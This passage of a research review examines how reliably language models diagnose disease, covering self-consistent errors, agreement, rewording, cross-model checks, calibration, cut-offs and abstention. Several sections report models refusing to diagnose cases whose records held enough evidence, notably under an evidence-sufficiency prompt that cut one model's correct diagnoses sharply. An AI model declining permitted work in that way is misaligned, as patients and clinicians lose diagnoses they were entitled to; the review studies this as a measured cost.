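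Tan and colleagues also tested how well several signals separate wrong answers from right ones. One was semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers spread. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy is low whenever the samples agree, even if they are wrong.

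The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86 for detecting errors that varied across samples, and 0.46 to 0.63 for self-consistent ones. So using token probabilities instead of counting answers doesn't solve the problem, at least for these models.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to create more errors of this kind. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their assistant versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95, made up 0.2% to 0.5% of the base models' answers and 2.5% to 9.3% of the assistants'.

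Huang and colleagues then drew ten new answers to each question on which a model had made a confident error. In the assistant models, 68.4% of the errors recurred unchanged. The AUROC of semantic entropy for distinguishing right from wrong answers was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in assistants. In a separate test, taking the majority of ten answers removed only 22 (6.8%) of one Llama assistant's 324 confident errors.

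The 68.4% figure partly reflects the sampling settings. The software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reached 90% of the probability. If one token has 95%, it is the only candidate, so every sample contains it. If that single token is the error, resampling would repeat it every time. Looser settings would probably have produced more variation, though a token with 95% probability would still appear in most samples.

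These tests used factual questions and models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to diagnosis or to current models. The mechanism should still apply, since it only requires the model to put most of its probability on a wrong answer.

### Agreement as a confidence score

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* is the largest test of agreement as a confidence score among these studies, with 265,000 samples. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put hard questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (2025) and sampled each answer 50 times. The table shows the results for graduate-level science questions with four options, when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning.

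| Model | Majority answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most often, but their agreement was only a weak sign that the answer was right. The majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. These figures imply an error rate of about 65% when fewer samples agreed. A system that accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would still have accepted nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

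Many of these errors also persisted when the prompt changed. The participants wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. An average of only 2.5 participants sampled each question under the same condition, which makes that figure less striking. Some questions were also ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, which inflates the error rates.

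Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When the study shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models chose the last option, D, about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. A diagnostic prompt that offers "A" for disease and "B" for no disease could produce the same false agreement, because every sample would share the model's preference for a letter.

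In a smaller check on newer Anthropic models, with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Opus was more consistent than Sonnet but less accurate. Agreement is evidently much more useful as a sign of correctness for some models than for others.

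### Diagnoses that never change

The clearest medical example of perfect consistency is in Subedi's *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025). He wrote 52 cases covering 39 conditions and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o in February 2025. Each case had four versions that differed in details such as the patient's background or the phrasing of the complaint, and each model diagnosed each version three times. For every case, each model gave the same diagnosis, or a synonym for it, all 12 times.

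Subedi didn't measure whether those diagnoses were right, so the 100% figure is compatible with any level of accuracy. Every prompt told the model that it was a medical doctor and asked for a final diagnosis without explanations or alternatives. Only the patient's description varied, so if that request pushed the models toward naming a disease, the push was present in all 624 queries to each model.

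In another experiment, Subedi added irrelevant details to ten of the cases, such as a patient's faith in apple cider vinegar or a comparison of pain to stepping on a Lego brick. The symptoms, examination findings and test results stayed the same, yet Gemini changed its diagnosis in four cases and ChatGPT in three. Subedi ran each version only once per model, but random variation is unlikely to explain the changes because both models had been perfectly consistent before. Although ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, they show that a model can give the same diagnosis 12 times and still change it because of a medically irrelevant remark. Some of the new diagnoses were less serious, including one that replaced an urgent heart diagnosis.

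A second medical study did measure accuracy. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled diagnoses from small open models and used the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. On 288 descriptions of symptoms with six possible diagnoses, the medically trained model AlpaCare-7B gave these results:

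| Spread among the samples | Cases | Diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 223 | 59.6% |
| Moderate | 39 | 35.9% |
| Wide | 26 | 3.8% |

AlpaCare's samples agreed almost perfectly in 77% of cases, and the model was wrong in about 40% of those. These cases account for roughly 90 of its 140 errors. AlpaCare was one of the weakest models in the study, and the temperature of 0.2 made its samples more alike, so a stronger model at a higher temperature would probably do better.

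### When more samples help

Agreement among samples is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right, but AlpaCare's results show that disagreement is good evidence of a problem. When its answers varied widely, only one diagnosis in 26 was right, so a doctor would have been wise to distrust all of them.

Sampling also reduces errors that come from chance. In the example of the healthy patient, a single run under the third wording gives a false positive 25% of the time, while the majority of nine runs does so only 5% of the time. Under the second wording, the majority vote lowers the rate from 40% to 27%, but under the first it raises the rate from 97% to almost 100%. A majority vote lowers the false positive rate when the rate for a single run is below 50% and raises it when that rate is above 50%.

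Agreement can also show when further sampling would be a waste. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, stopping once the samples reached a consensus took about 20 samples on average instead of 50. This saved money but did not make the answers more trustworthy, since about 60% of the majority answers were wrong either way.

Agreement was a somewhat better sign of a correct answer when the model reasoned first. When participants asked GPT-4.1 mini the science questions with and without written reasoning, 59% of results reached 80% agreement in both conditions, but 39% of those answers were wrong without reasoning and 28% with it. This may be because the runs followed different lines of reasoning, or because reasoning made the model more accurate, as its overall accuracy rose from 52% to 58%. If the prompt steers the model toward an answer, reasoning doesn't remove that influence, because every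 run starts from the same prompt.

### Changing the wording

When a question's wording pushes a model toward an answer, repeated samples all share that push, but rewording the question can reveal it. Cox and colleagues tested how best to use a limited number of samples. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model long since replaced, answer factual questions from two collections, with either 6 or 12 samples per question. The AUROC in the table measures how well variation among the answers separated wrong answers from right ones.

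| Samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six with one wording | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| One with each of six wordings | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| Twelve with one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| Two with each of six wordings | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers to six wordings were slightly more informative than 12 answers to one wording. When Cox and colleagues spread 12 samples over six wordings instead of one, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for the assistant model Llama 2-Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for its base model. Rewording may therefore help base models less, but nearly everyone who asks for a diagnosis uses an assistant model.

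The medical evidence for rewording is weaker. Sharma and colleagues compared several sources of confidence on published case reports with seven possible diagnoses, using six open models:

| Source of confidence | Diagnoses right | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples with one prompt | 76.7% | 0.584 |
| Eight paraphrased prompts | 52.0% | 0.694 |
| Token probability of the chosen option | 46.4% | 0.760 |

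Repeated sampling gave the most accurate diagnoses of the three methods but was the worst at showing which diagnoses were wrong. The paraphrases had a higher AUROC, but the two methods made different errors. On a measure that adjusts for accuracy, where lower is better, the paraphrases did slightly worse than repeated sampling (0.167 against 0.153). The low temperature may also have hurt repeated sampling. At a temperature of 0.2, a one-word label with a probability of 60% would appear in about 88% of samples, which hides much of the model's doubt.

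Newer models can give nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, yet still depend heavily on its wording. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on choosing 20 genes from a fixed table of statistical results. Each model gave almost identical lists over ten runs of the same prompt. But between two similar wordings of the request, Gemini's lists shared only about three genes, while GPT-5.2's shared about 17 and Claude's shared all 20.

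Gemini's result closely parallels the healthy patient in the example. Its answers barely varied when the same wording was repeated, but varied a great deal between wordings. The two requests weren't quite equivalent, though, because one put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size. A careful analyst might also have changed the list of genes. Gene selection is also a fairly different task from diagnosis.

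The same difficulty would arise in a diagnostic test. "Could this be lupus?" and "Does this patient meet the criteria for lupus?" are different questions, and a model that answers yes to the first and no to the second may be right both times. Useful paraphrases have to keep the meaning fixed while changing the phrase that might steer the model. Subedi's four versions of each case reworded only the patient's description, so they couldn't have shown whether the wording of the request steered the model.

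### Comparing different models

A second model offers another check, since it may not share the first model's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how much more a model disagrees with other models than with itself:

extra disagreement = disagreement with other models − disagreement with itself

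They compare free-text answers by meaning, but the idea also applies easily to yes-or-no labels. Suppose the first model says yes to a healthy patient with probability 0.97. Two of its own samples disagree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). If a second model says yes with probability 0.30, one sample from each model will disagree about 69% of the time. The extra disagreement of 63 percentage points is a clear warning that sampling the first model alone could not have provided. If the second model says yes with probability 0.95, the extra disagreement is only 2 points, which is too small to serve as a warning.

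Hamidieh and colleagues tested the measure on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation, with five open models from different developers. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers showed significantly more disagreement with other models than right ones did. This difference faded as the model's own answers became more varied, so a second model helps most where repeated sampling fails. The measure also worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, which is encouraging for questions about whether a disease is present.

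Using several models doesn't necessarily require more samples. Hamidieh and colleagues found that two samples from each of five models separated right answers from wrong ones better than ten samples from one model. The choice of models matters, however, because near-copies of the first model will repeat its answers, so their agreement adds no information. A much weaker model will often disagree because of its own mistakes, so doctors would end up checking many correct diagnoses.

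Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a small classifier on the second model's internal states, and combined its score with that of a similar classifier for the first model. When they trained the classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from between 0.69 and 0.79 to between 0.79 and 0.88. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but it requires access to both models' internal states, which commercial services rarely provide.

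The benefit of checking one model's answers with another depends on how often the two make the same mistake, and the evidence on this conflicts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated across samples. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 of 46 science questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. The models' general preferences among the options would have produced about five matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also matched GPT-4.1 on ten of the 14 questions that both got wrong.

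These figures have different denominators, which explains part of the gap. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, as it did overall, then Haiku repeated roughly four in ten of those errors, still far above 9.6%. Tan's second model was also much larger than the first and could presumably answer many of the questions correctly. The form of the question probably matters too, because a four-option question has only three wrong answers, far fewer than an open question about a person or place.

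A yes-or-no diagnosis has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong about a patient always agree. Suppose two models each label 20% of healthy people positive. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 4% of healthy people, and requiring two positive labels would remove most of the false positives. But if the same features of the record cause errors in both models, they could be wrong about the same 20%, and requiring two positive labels would remove none.

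### When every wording or model has the same bias

Rewording the prompt or using a second model can expose only the part of an error that varies between wordings or models. For example, suppose a healthy patient's record contributes −1 to the log-odds of yes, and three wordings contribute a further −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The probabilities of yes are then 18%, 27% and 38%, and all three labels are correctly no. If all three wordings also name the disease, and naming it adds 3 to the log-odds, the probabilities become 82%, 88% and 92%. All three labels are now wrong, but the variance between wordings is only 0.002, which would suggest that wording hardly matters.

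Claude Opus 4.5's results in the gene study show that stable answers aren't necessarily reliable. It chose the same genes under both wordings, which makes it look like the most dependable of the three models. But its choices had no overlap with the correct list in any of the three selection tasks that Riasat scored against the standard statistical method. In a separate ranking task, it returned 20 gene names in each run that didn't appear in the table. Claude may not have been using the table, in which case rewording the request would have had little effect.

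Models from different developers can share a bias because they learned from much the same text. GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude all got the same six of the 46 science questions wrong. Flawed questions may explain some of these errors, since on at least one question all four models chose the same answer, which differed from the one marked correct. In medicine, written case descriptions rarely feature healthy people, which could lead every model to expect disease too often, however the prompt is worded.

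Sharma and colleagues' method gives a medical example of an error that two different systems failed to expose. Their classifier has the language model write imaginary patient descriptions for each possible disease, rather than asking it for a diagnosis. An embedding model from OpenAI then measures how closely each description resembles the real case. Over several rounds, the classifier shifts its probability toward the diseases whose descriptions match best. On the published case reports, its confidence figures were much more useful than those from repeated sampling, with an AUROC of 0.923 for finding errors.

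They also tested the classifier on 300 written cases of three mouth conditions: a cancer, a mucocele (a harmless mucus-filled swelling), and a disorder of the tongue's surface. In the results they examined, it made 12 errors, and each time it mistook the cancer for a mucocele. It gave these wrong diagnoses an average probability of 89%, and close to 100% in five cases. Missing a cancer is the opposite of over-diagnosis, but the confidence figures were just as misleading.

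Sharma and colleagues attribute such errors to a bias shared by the language model and the embedding model. If the imaginary cancer descriptions omit a feature that distinguishes the real cancers, a case with that feature may look more like a mucocele, however many descriptions the model writes. They didn't test this explanation directly. They suggest that catching these errors requires a signal from outside both systems, such as a different embedding model or a rule that sends cases with certain clinical features to a doctor even when the classifier is confident.

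## What reduces false positives and overconfidence

A clinic can check the model against patients whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed, since those diagnoses don't share the model's biases. It can then use the results to adjust c, the model's threshold for a positive diagnosis. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more disease. Better evidence or a more structured task may instead raise d′, the model's ability to distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't, and so reduce both kinds of error. Recalibration corrects the model's confidence figures but may not change any diagnoses.

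In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, recalibration would replace the 90% probability of disease with 60% and the 20% with 10%, the shares of patients in each group who were ill. That would lower the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.180. With a cut-off of 50%, the same 60 patients would still get a positive label, and 24 of those labels would be wrong. If only 10% of all the patients were ill, the corrected probability for the "yes" group would be 20%, which is below the cut-off, so recalibration would turn every positive label negative.

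*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, corrects its probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes. It adjusts its threshold in a separate step. Increasing the cut-off on the uncorrected scores from 0.50 to 0.56 raised specificity from 84.3% to 86.8% but lowered sensitivity from 47.3% to 43.7%. Among 1,000 people with 100 true cases, the higher cut-off would remove about 22 false positives and miss about four more cases.

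### Subtracting the answer to an empty record

One way to correct a model's lean needs no patients at all. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, worked with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They ran the usual prompt with "N/A" in place of the review. An unbiased model should then have split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They divided each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and chose the label with the larger result. With two labels, this amounts to a subtraction:

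corrected log-odds = log-odds with the case − log-odds with the empty input

Here the empty input has log-odds of 0.48, so a review needs a probability above 61.8%, rather than 50%, to count as positive. Zhao and colleagues called this method contextual calibration, although it corrects the labels and doesn't aim to match confidence to accuracy. It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

In a diagnostic prompt, the empty input would be a blank patient record. If a leading phrase adds the same amount to the log-odds with or without a record, subtracting the blank record's log-odds removes that amount. But it also removes any information the model has about how common the disease is. For a disease that affects 10% of patients, an accurate model should give a blank record a 10% probability, or log-odds of −2.2. Subtracting −2.2 raises every patient's log-odds by 2.2 and creates false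 positives. A clinic would have to add back the log-odds of its own base rate.

A blank input may not be neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model judging whether an answer follows from a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model leaned toward saying the answer followed, probably because the two texts matched. The paper proposes subtracting the average over a batch of real cases instead.

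Using the average case as the threshold would produce more false positives when a disease is rare. Suppose a model with d′ = 1.5 and no bias (c = 0) sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill. Because most patients are healthy, the average case lies at −0.6, well on the healthy side of the midpoint between the two groups. Moving the threshold there raises the number of false positives from 204 to 396. The method pushes the positive rate toward one half, which suits a balanced test set but not a clinic screening for a rare disease.

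*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes these methods with one formula. In each, the model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a reference point. The methods differ only in whether that point comes from a blank input, random words from the same subject area, or the batch average, so none of them can improve how well the model ranks patients.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) avoided the problem of unequal groups by averaging over about 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers for each answer. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, their correction raised the accuracy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 88%. The assistant version started at 87% and gained only two points. On two other sets, it gained half a point or nothing.

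They also tested whether corrections from one setting worked in another. Only 10% of transfers between prompts or between models kept at least 80% of the benefit, which was the threshold for success. A correction measured with one diagnostic question would therefore probably fail if someone reworded the question.

Contextual calibration can also fail when labels are several words long. It divides a label's probability by that label's probability on a blank input, which is tiny for a long label such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the result can be greatly inflated. One-word labels avoid this problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that contextual calibration cut the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on eight text tasks from 54% to 15%. Adjusting for label length before dividing raised the average to 64%, although F1 fell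 on a simple news-sorting task.

### Choosing a cut-off on local cases

A clinic with labelled patients can look directly for the cut-off that works best. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues did this in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026), with MedGemma-27B and chest X-rays that its developers had not used in training. They rescaled the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1 and tried different cut-offs on 234 X-rays. They chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, then tested it on 668 other X-rays.

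| Statement the model judged | Cut-off for "yes" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The X-ray is normal | 0.5 (default) | 0% | 100% |
| | 0.005 | 94.5% | 69.6% |
| It shows fluid around the lungs | 0.5 (default) | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| | 0.072 | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| It shows support devices, such as tubes | 0.5 (default) | 99.4% | 10.8% |
| | 0.899 | 74.0% | 81.9% |

By default, the model never called an X-ray normal, so it would have flagged every healthy person. Its output still helped distinguish normal X-rays from abnormal ones. With a cut-off of 0.005, the model recognised nearly all the normal X-rays, but it also called 30% of the abnormal ones normal, which is a lot of disease to miss.

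For 11 of 13 findings, the best local cut-off was below 0.5 because the model tended to answer "no". The prompt's instruction to answer "no" for indeterminate images may partly explain this. Using the local cut-off for these findings therefore adds false positives. In 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have fluid around the lungs, it would find 15 more cases and produce 97 more false positives.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how the clinic weighs missed cases against false alarms. Maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity treats a one-point gain in either as equally valuable. At a base rate of 10%, this is right only if missing a case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A clinic that worries about false positives should choose its cut-off using its own base rate and estimates of the two harms.

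Changing the threshold can't fix a model that doesn't distinguish images with a disease from images without it. MedGemma's AUROC for glaucoma in eye photographs was 0.494, which Wienholt and colleagues could not improve by moving the threshold. A different model may help. On the chest X-rays, MedGemma-27B averaged an AUROC of 0.819 and the general model Gemma 3 27B only 0.535, though the general model did better on both sets of skin images. Better input can also help, as outlining the lesion did with Park and Park's eye photographs.

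The method also needs enough patients with each condition. None of the 234 X-rays used to choose the cut-offs showed a fracture, so Wienholt and colleagues couldn't set a cut-off for fractures. *MoBayes* (2026), a system that diagnoses patients through conversation, used a single confidence cut-off for all diseases because 50 cases gave too few examples of each. If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, a clinic can apply a cut-off to the probabilities written in the model's answer, but on the chest X-rays these ranked patients less well than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.743.

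### Recalibrating and withholding doubtful answers

Recalibration uses the same kind of data. For each task, the clinic groups its labelled cases by the model's stated confidence, measures how often the model is right in each group, and reports that figure instead of the stated confidence. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that the probabilities from Jev, the model that returns only probabilities for listed options, were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but too high on diagnostic cases from the same specialty. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 52 diagnostic cases.

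Recalibration matters most when a clinic withholds answers below a fixed confidence level. On Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's examination questions, a 90% cut-off would have withheld only 7% of GPT-6 Sol's answers and let through 180 of its 237 errors. For Jev, the same cut-off would have withheld 47% of answers and let through 48 of 346 errors.

Jev looks much safer in that comparison, mostly because it withheld many more answers. When GPT-6 Sol also withheld about 47% of its answers, the rest were 94% accurate, slightly better than Jev's. Its confidence ranked the answers well enough, but the 90% threshold was too low. Reaching that accuracy still meant withholding nearly half the answers, most of which were right.

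### Having the model check its diagnoses

Sarma and colleagues' follow-up prompt, which raised the PPV of four models' psychiatric diagnoses, works by elimination. The model first lists its diagnoses for a case. A new prompt then shows it two of them and asks whether both are necessary or one explains the other better. If the model keeps only one, the other leaves the list, and the process moves on to the next pair. Sarma and colleagues report these totals for 106 cases:

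| Model | Wrong diagnoses, before and after | Right diagnoses, before and after | Wrong ones removed per right one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 → 79 | 124 → 121 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 → 72 | 125 → 120 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 → 67 | 127 → 121 | 3.2 |
| o3-pro | 48 → 40 | 135 → 126 | 0.9 |

The check worked very well for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It removed 57 diagnoses, only three of them correct, while removing 57 at random would have lost about 27 correct ones, so the model was using information about the case that it hadn't used in its first answer. For o3-pro, the most accurate model, the check removed more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Sarma and colleagues rate o3-pro with the check as the best overall because its PPV rose from 76% to 78%, but a clinic that cares about missed disorders would probably leave the check out. The fall in sensitivity wasn't statistically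 significant, though all four models lost correct diagnoses.

This version of the check needs at least two diagnoses to compare. It therefore can't remove a single wrong diagnosis given to a healthy person, which is the simplest kind of false positive.

Comparing each diagnosis with its official criteria could remove that limit. The model would take one criterion at a time, quote the evidence for it, and mark it as met, not met or not recorded. A rule outside the model would then count the criteria met and drop any diagnosis with too few, even if it was the only one listed. The group's earlier decision trees, which greatly reduced wrong diagnoses, worked similarly. Only prompting the model to check the criteria might help less, because the model would still make the final judgment.

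Splitting a choice into separate yes-or-no questions doesn't reliably help by itself. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 15 medical datasets, first with a list of options and then with a yes-or-no question about each option. The option with the highest probability of "yes" counted as the answer. With the separate questions, accuracy rose by 5.4 points for Kimi-K2.6 but fell by 2.8 for Gemma 4 31B and 3.8 for Qwen3.8-27B. This method always selects one option, so it can't return "none of these" unless that is on the list.

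### Allowing "insufficient information"

A model that is allowed to decline to diagnose could avoid some false positives, if it declines in the right cases. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) built a test of this called Safe-Psych from English translations of 1,048 notes on patients at a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. About 9% of the notes did not support a diagnosis.

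The researchers then gave the full notes to nine models and told them to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases with insufficient evidence, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B diagnosed fewer of them, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with sufficient evidence. In 1,000 such notes, a model that diagnosed 60% of the insufficient cases would make about 54 unsupported diagnoses, while Mistral would withhold more than 500 supported ones.

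Safe-Psych also showed models the notes one section at a time. When the prompt didn't mention asking for more information, GPT-5.4 asked for it after the opening section in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists would have waited, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. Telling the models that they could ask or abstain made premature diagnoses much rarer, but many patients then never received a diagnosis.

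The line between sufficient and insufficient notes was unclear even to the psychiatrists, who disagreed about 10% of the notes, more than the 9% that both called insufficient. All the patients were in a psychiatric hospital, so many of the diagnoses that the notes didn't support may still have been correct. The results show that models are poor at recognising insufficient evidence, but don't give a false-positive rate.

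### How the option is worded

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to medical questions with one of three ways to decline. On difficult published cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time when that was the replacement, compared with 25% for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". Otherwise it chose a wrong answer.

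The three phrases differ in meaning, although Guo and colleagues treat them as different ways of expressing the same caution. A model that has ruled out every option can truthfully choose "None of the Above" but not "I don't know". This difference may explain some of the drop from 50% to 25%. Even with the most favourable wording, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in half of the cases.

Offering "I don't know" alongside "None of the Above" hardly helped. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, and its share of wrong answers on the difficult cases rose by three percentage points. When it reasoned first, that share fell by six points on the same cases but rose by seven on licensing questions. Each set had only 400 questions for this model, so chance may explain some of these changes, but they give no reason to expect a benefit.

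Du and colleagues likewise found that most of the 23 models they tested were poor at noticing when the right answer was missing and at using an optional "abstain" choice. A confidence cut-off doesn't fully solve this. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, when the true diagnosis wasn't on the list, six of nine model configurations gave a diagnosis that a 90% cut-off would have accepted.

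Models abstain too much on another kind of question, true-or-false logic puzzles. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding "Unknown" as an option. Three small commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Without that option, the models got about 66% of the questions they had answered "Unknown" right. A random extra option such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

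Ling and colleagues conclude that much of the abstention came from having an extra option, not from real doubt. But the models did tend to abstain on the harder questions. Their accuracy was about 79% on all the questions and about 91% on the ones they still answered. Of every 100 questions, they withheld about 23 answers that would have been right and 12 that would have been wrong. Losing two right answers to avoid one wrong one might be acceptable when deciding on a dangerous treatment, but not in routine screening.

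The same "insufficient information" option had little effect on multiple-choice questions, including medical ones, where the models chose it at most 2.5% of the time. A yes-or-no diagnosis looks more like a true-or-false puzzle, so adding the option there might produce far more abstentions than adding it to a list of diseases. This would be easy to test on patient records.

### Requiring an assessment of the evidence

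A prompt can make the model assess the evidence before it answers, rather than only giving it the option not to diagnose. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt with four headings: the evidence present, the evidence missing, whether the evidence is sufficient, and the answer. The prompt told the model to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient.

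Four 2026 models answered the same 300 medical questions with this prompt and with a plain one. Many of the questions lacked important details. A smaller OpenAI model judged whether each answer was unsafe, meaning that it committed to a diagnosis or plan on insufficient evidence without admitting the uncertainty or asking for what was missing. Overall, unsafe answers fell from 49.3% with the plain prompt to 24.7% with this one. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of cases with complete information.

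| Model | Unsafe answers, plain prompt | Unsafe answers, evidence prompt | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

With the prompt, correct diagnoses fell overall from 80.3% to 50.3% and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%, although all of these patients' records contained enough information for a diagnosis. The pooled fall of 30 points is larger than the plain average across the four models, which is about 19, so Gemini must have supplied more than an equal share of the cases. The prompt looks worthwhile for GPT-5.5 and Claude, but it reduced Gemini's correct diagnoses on complete cases from 75% to 17%.

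The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Two doctors reviewed 46 answers that the OpenAI judge had called unsafe and Claude Sonnet 5 had called safe, and they agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all of them, so the absolute rates in the table are probably much too high.

Afrasyab also checked whether the judge was merely rewarding the headings. On a subset of the questions, 46.7% of answers were unsafe with the plain prompt and 22.9% with the full evidence prompt. The rate was 37.7% with the same headings but no instruction to hold back, and 79.8% with the headings and an instruction to commit to an answer. The headings therefore accounted for some of the reduction, but the instruction to hold back accounted for more. Two rewordings of the evidence prompt reduced unsafe answers by about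 as much as the original.

The prompt changed what the models did when they held back. They asked for missing information in 64% of answers, up from 11%, which gives a doctor something to act on. By comparison, Zhang and Beheshti's conservative reviewer prompt mostly replaced false alarms with missed errors.

### A test protocol

To find out whether a remedy works for a particular model and disease, a clinic needs to test it on records with known diagnoses, under more than one wording. Each prompt should contain the same record and the same written criteria for the disease, so that only the question differs. For lupus, the questions could be:

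| Wording | Question | Answer that counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Does this patient meet the criteria above? | Yes |
| Disease-naming | Does this patient meet the criteria above for lupus? | Yes |
| Reversed | Does this patient fall short of the criteria above for lupus? | No |

The criteria should not name the disease, or the neutral wording won't be neutral. Every patient's record should go through all three versions of the prompt, with "yes" listed before "no" in half of the prompts and after it in the other half. A few runs should use a blank record.

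The share of ill patients in the test should match the share in the clinic. A test on 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, would estimate a sensitivity near 80% to within about 8 percentage points, and a false-positive rate near 20% to within about 3. For a disease that affects one patient in 100, the clinic can include extra ill patients and then use the real base rate to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV). The controls should include healthy people and people with other illnesses that cause similar symptoms, with a separate false-positive rate for each group. Doctors must have ruled out the disease in all controls without seeing the model's answer.

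Another group of records should come from an unfamiliar domain, such as a rare disease or notes in a language that is uncommon in the model's training data. If possible, these records should have the same d′ under the neutral wording as the familiar cases, so that a larger shift in c would suggest an effect of unfamiliarity itself.

The model should state a probability of disease with each label. For each prompt wording and group of records, the clinic calculates sensitivity, the false-positive rate, d′ and c. It also compares the average stated probability with the share of patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative labels.

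Evaluations should report how often a model abstains, separately for ill and healthy patients. If a model declines to answer for 30 of 100 ill patients and detects the illness in 63 of the other 70, its sensitivity is 90% among the patients it answered for but 63% among all of them. The lower figure is the relevant one unless a doctor follows up every abstention.

The clinic should choose any cut-off, correction or new prompt using half of the patients and measure its effect on the other half. It should repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, because Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections rarely kept working after either change.
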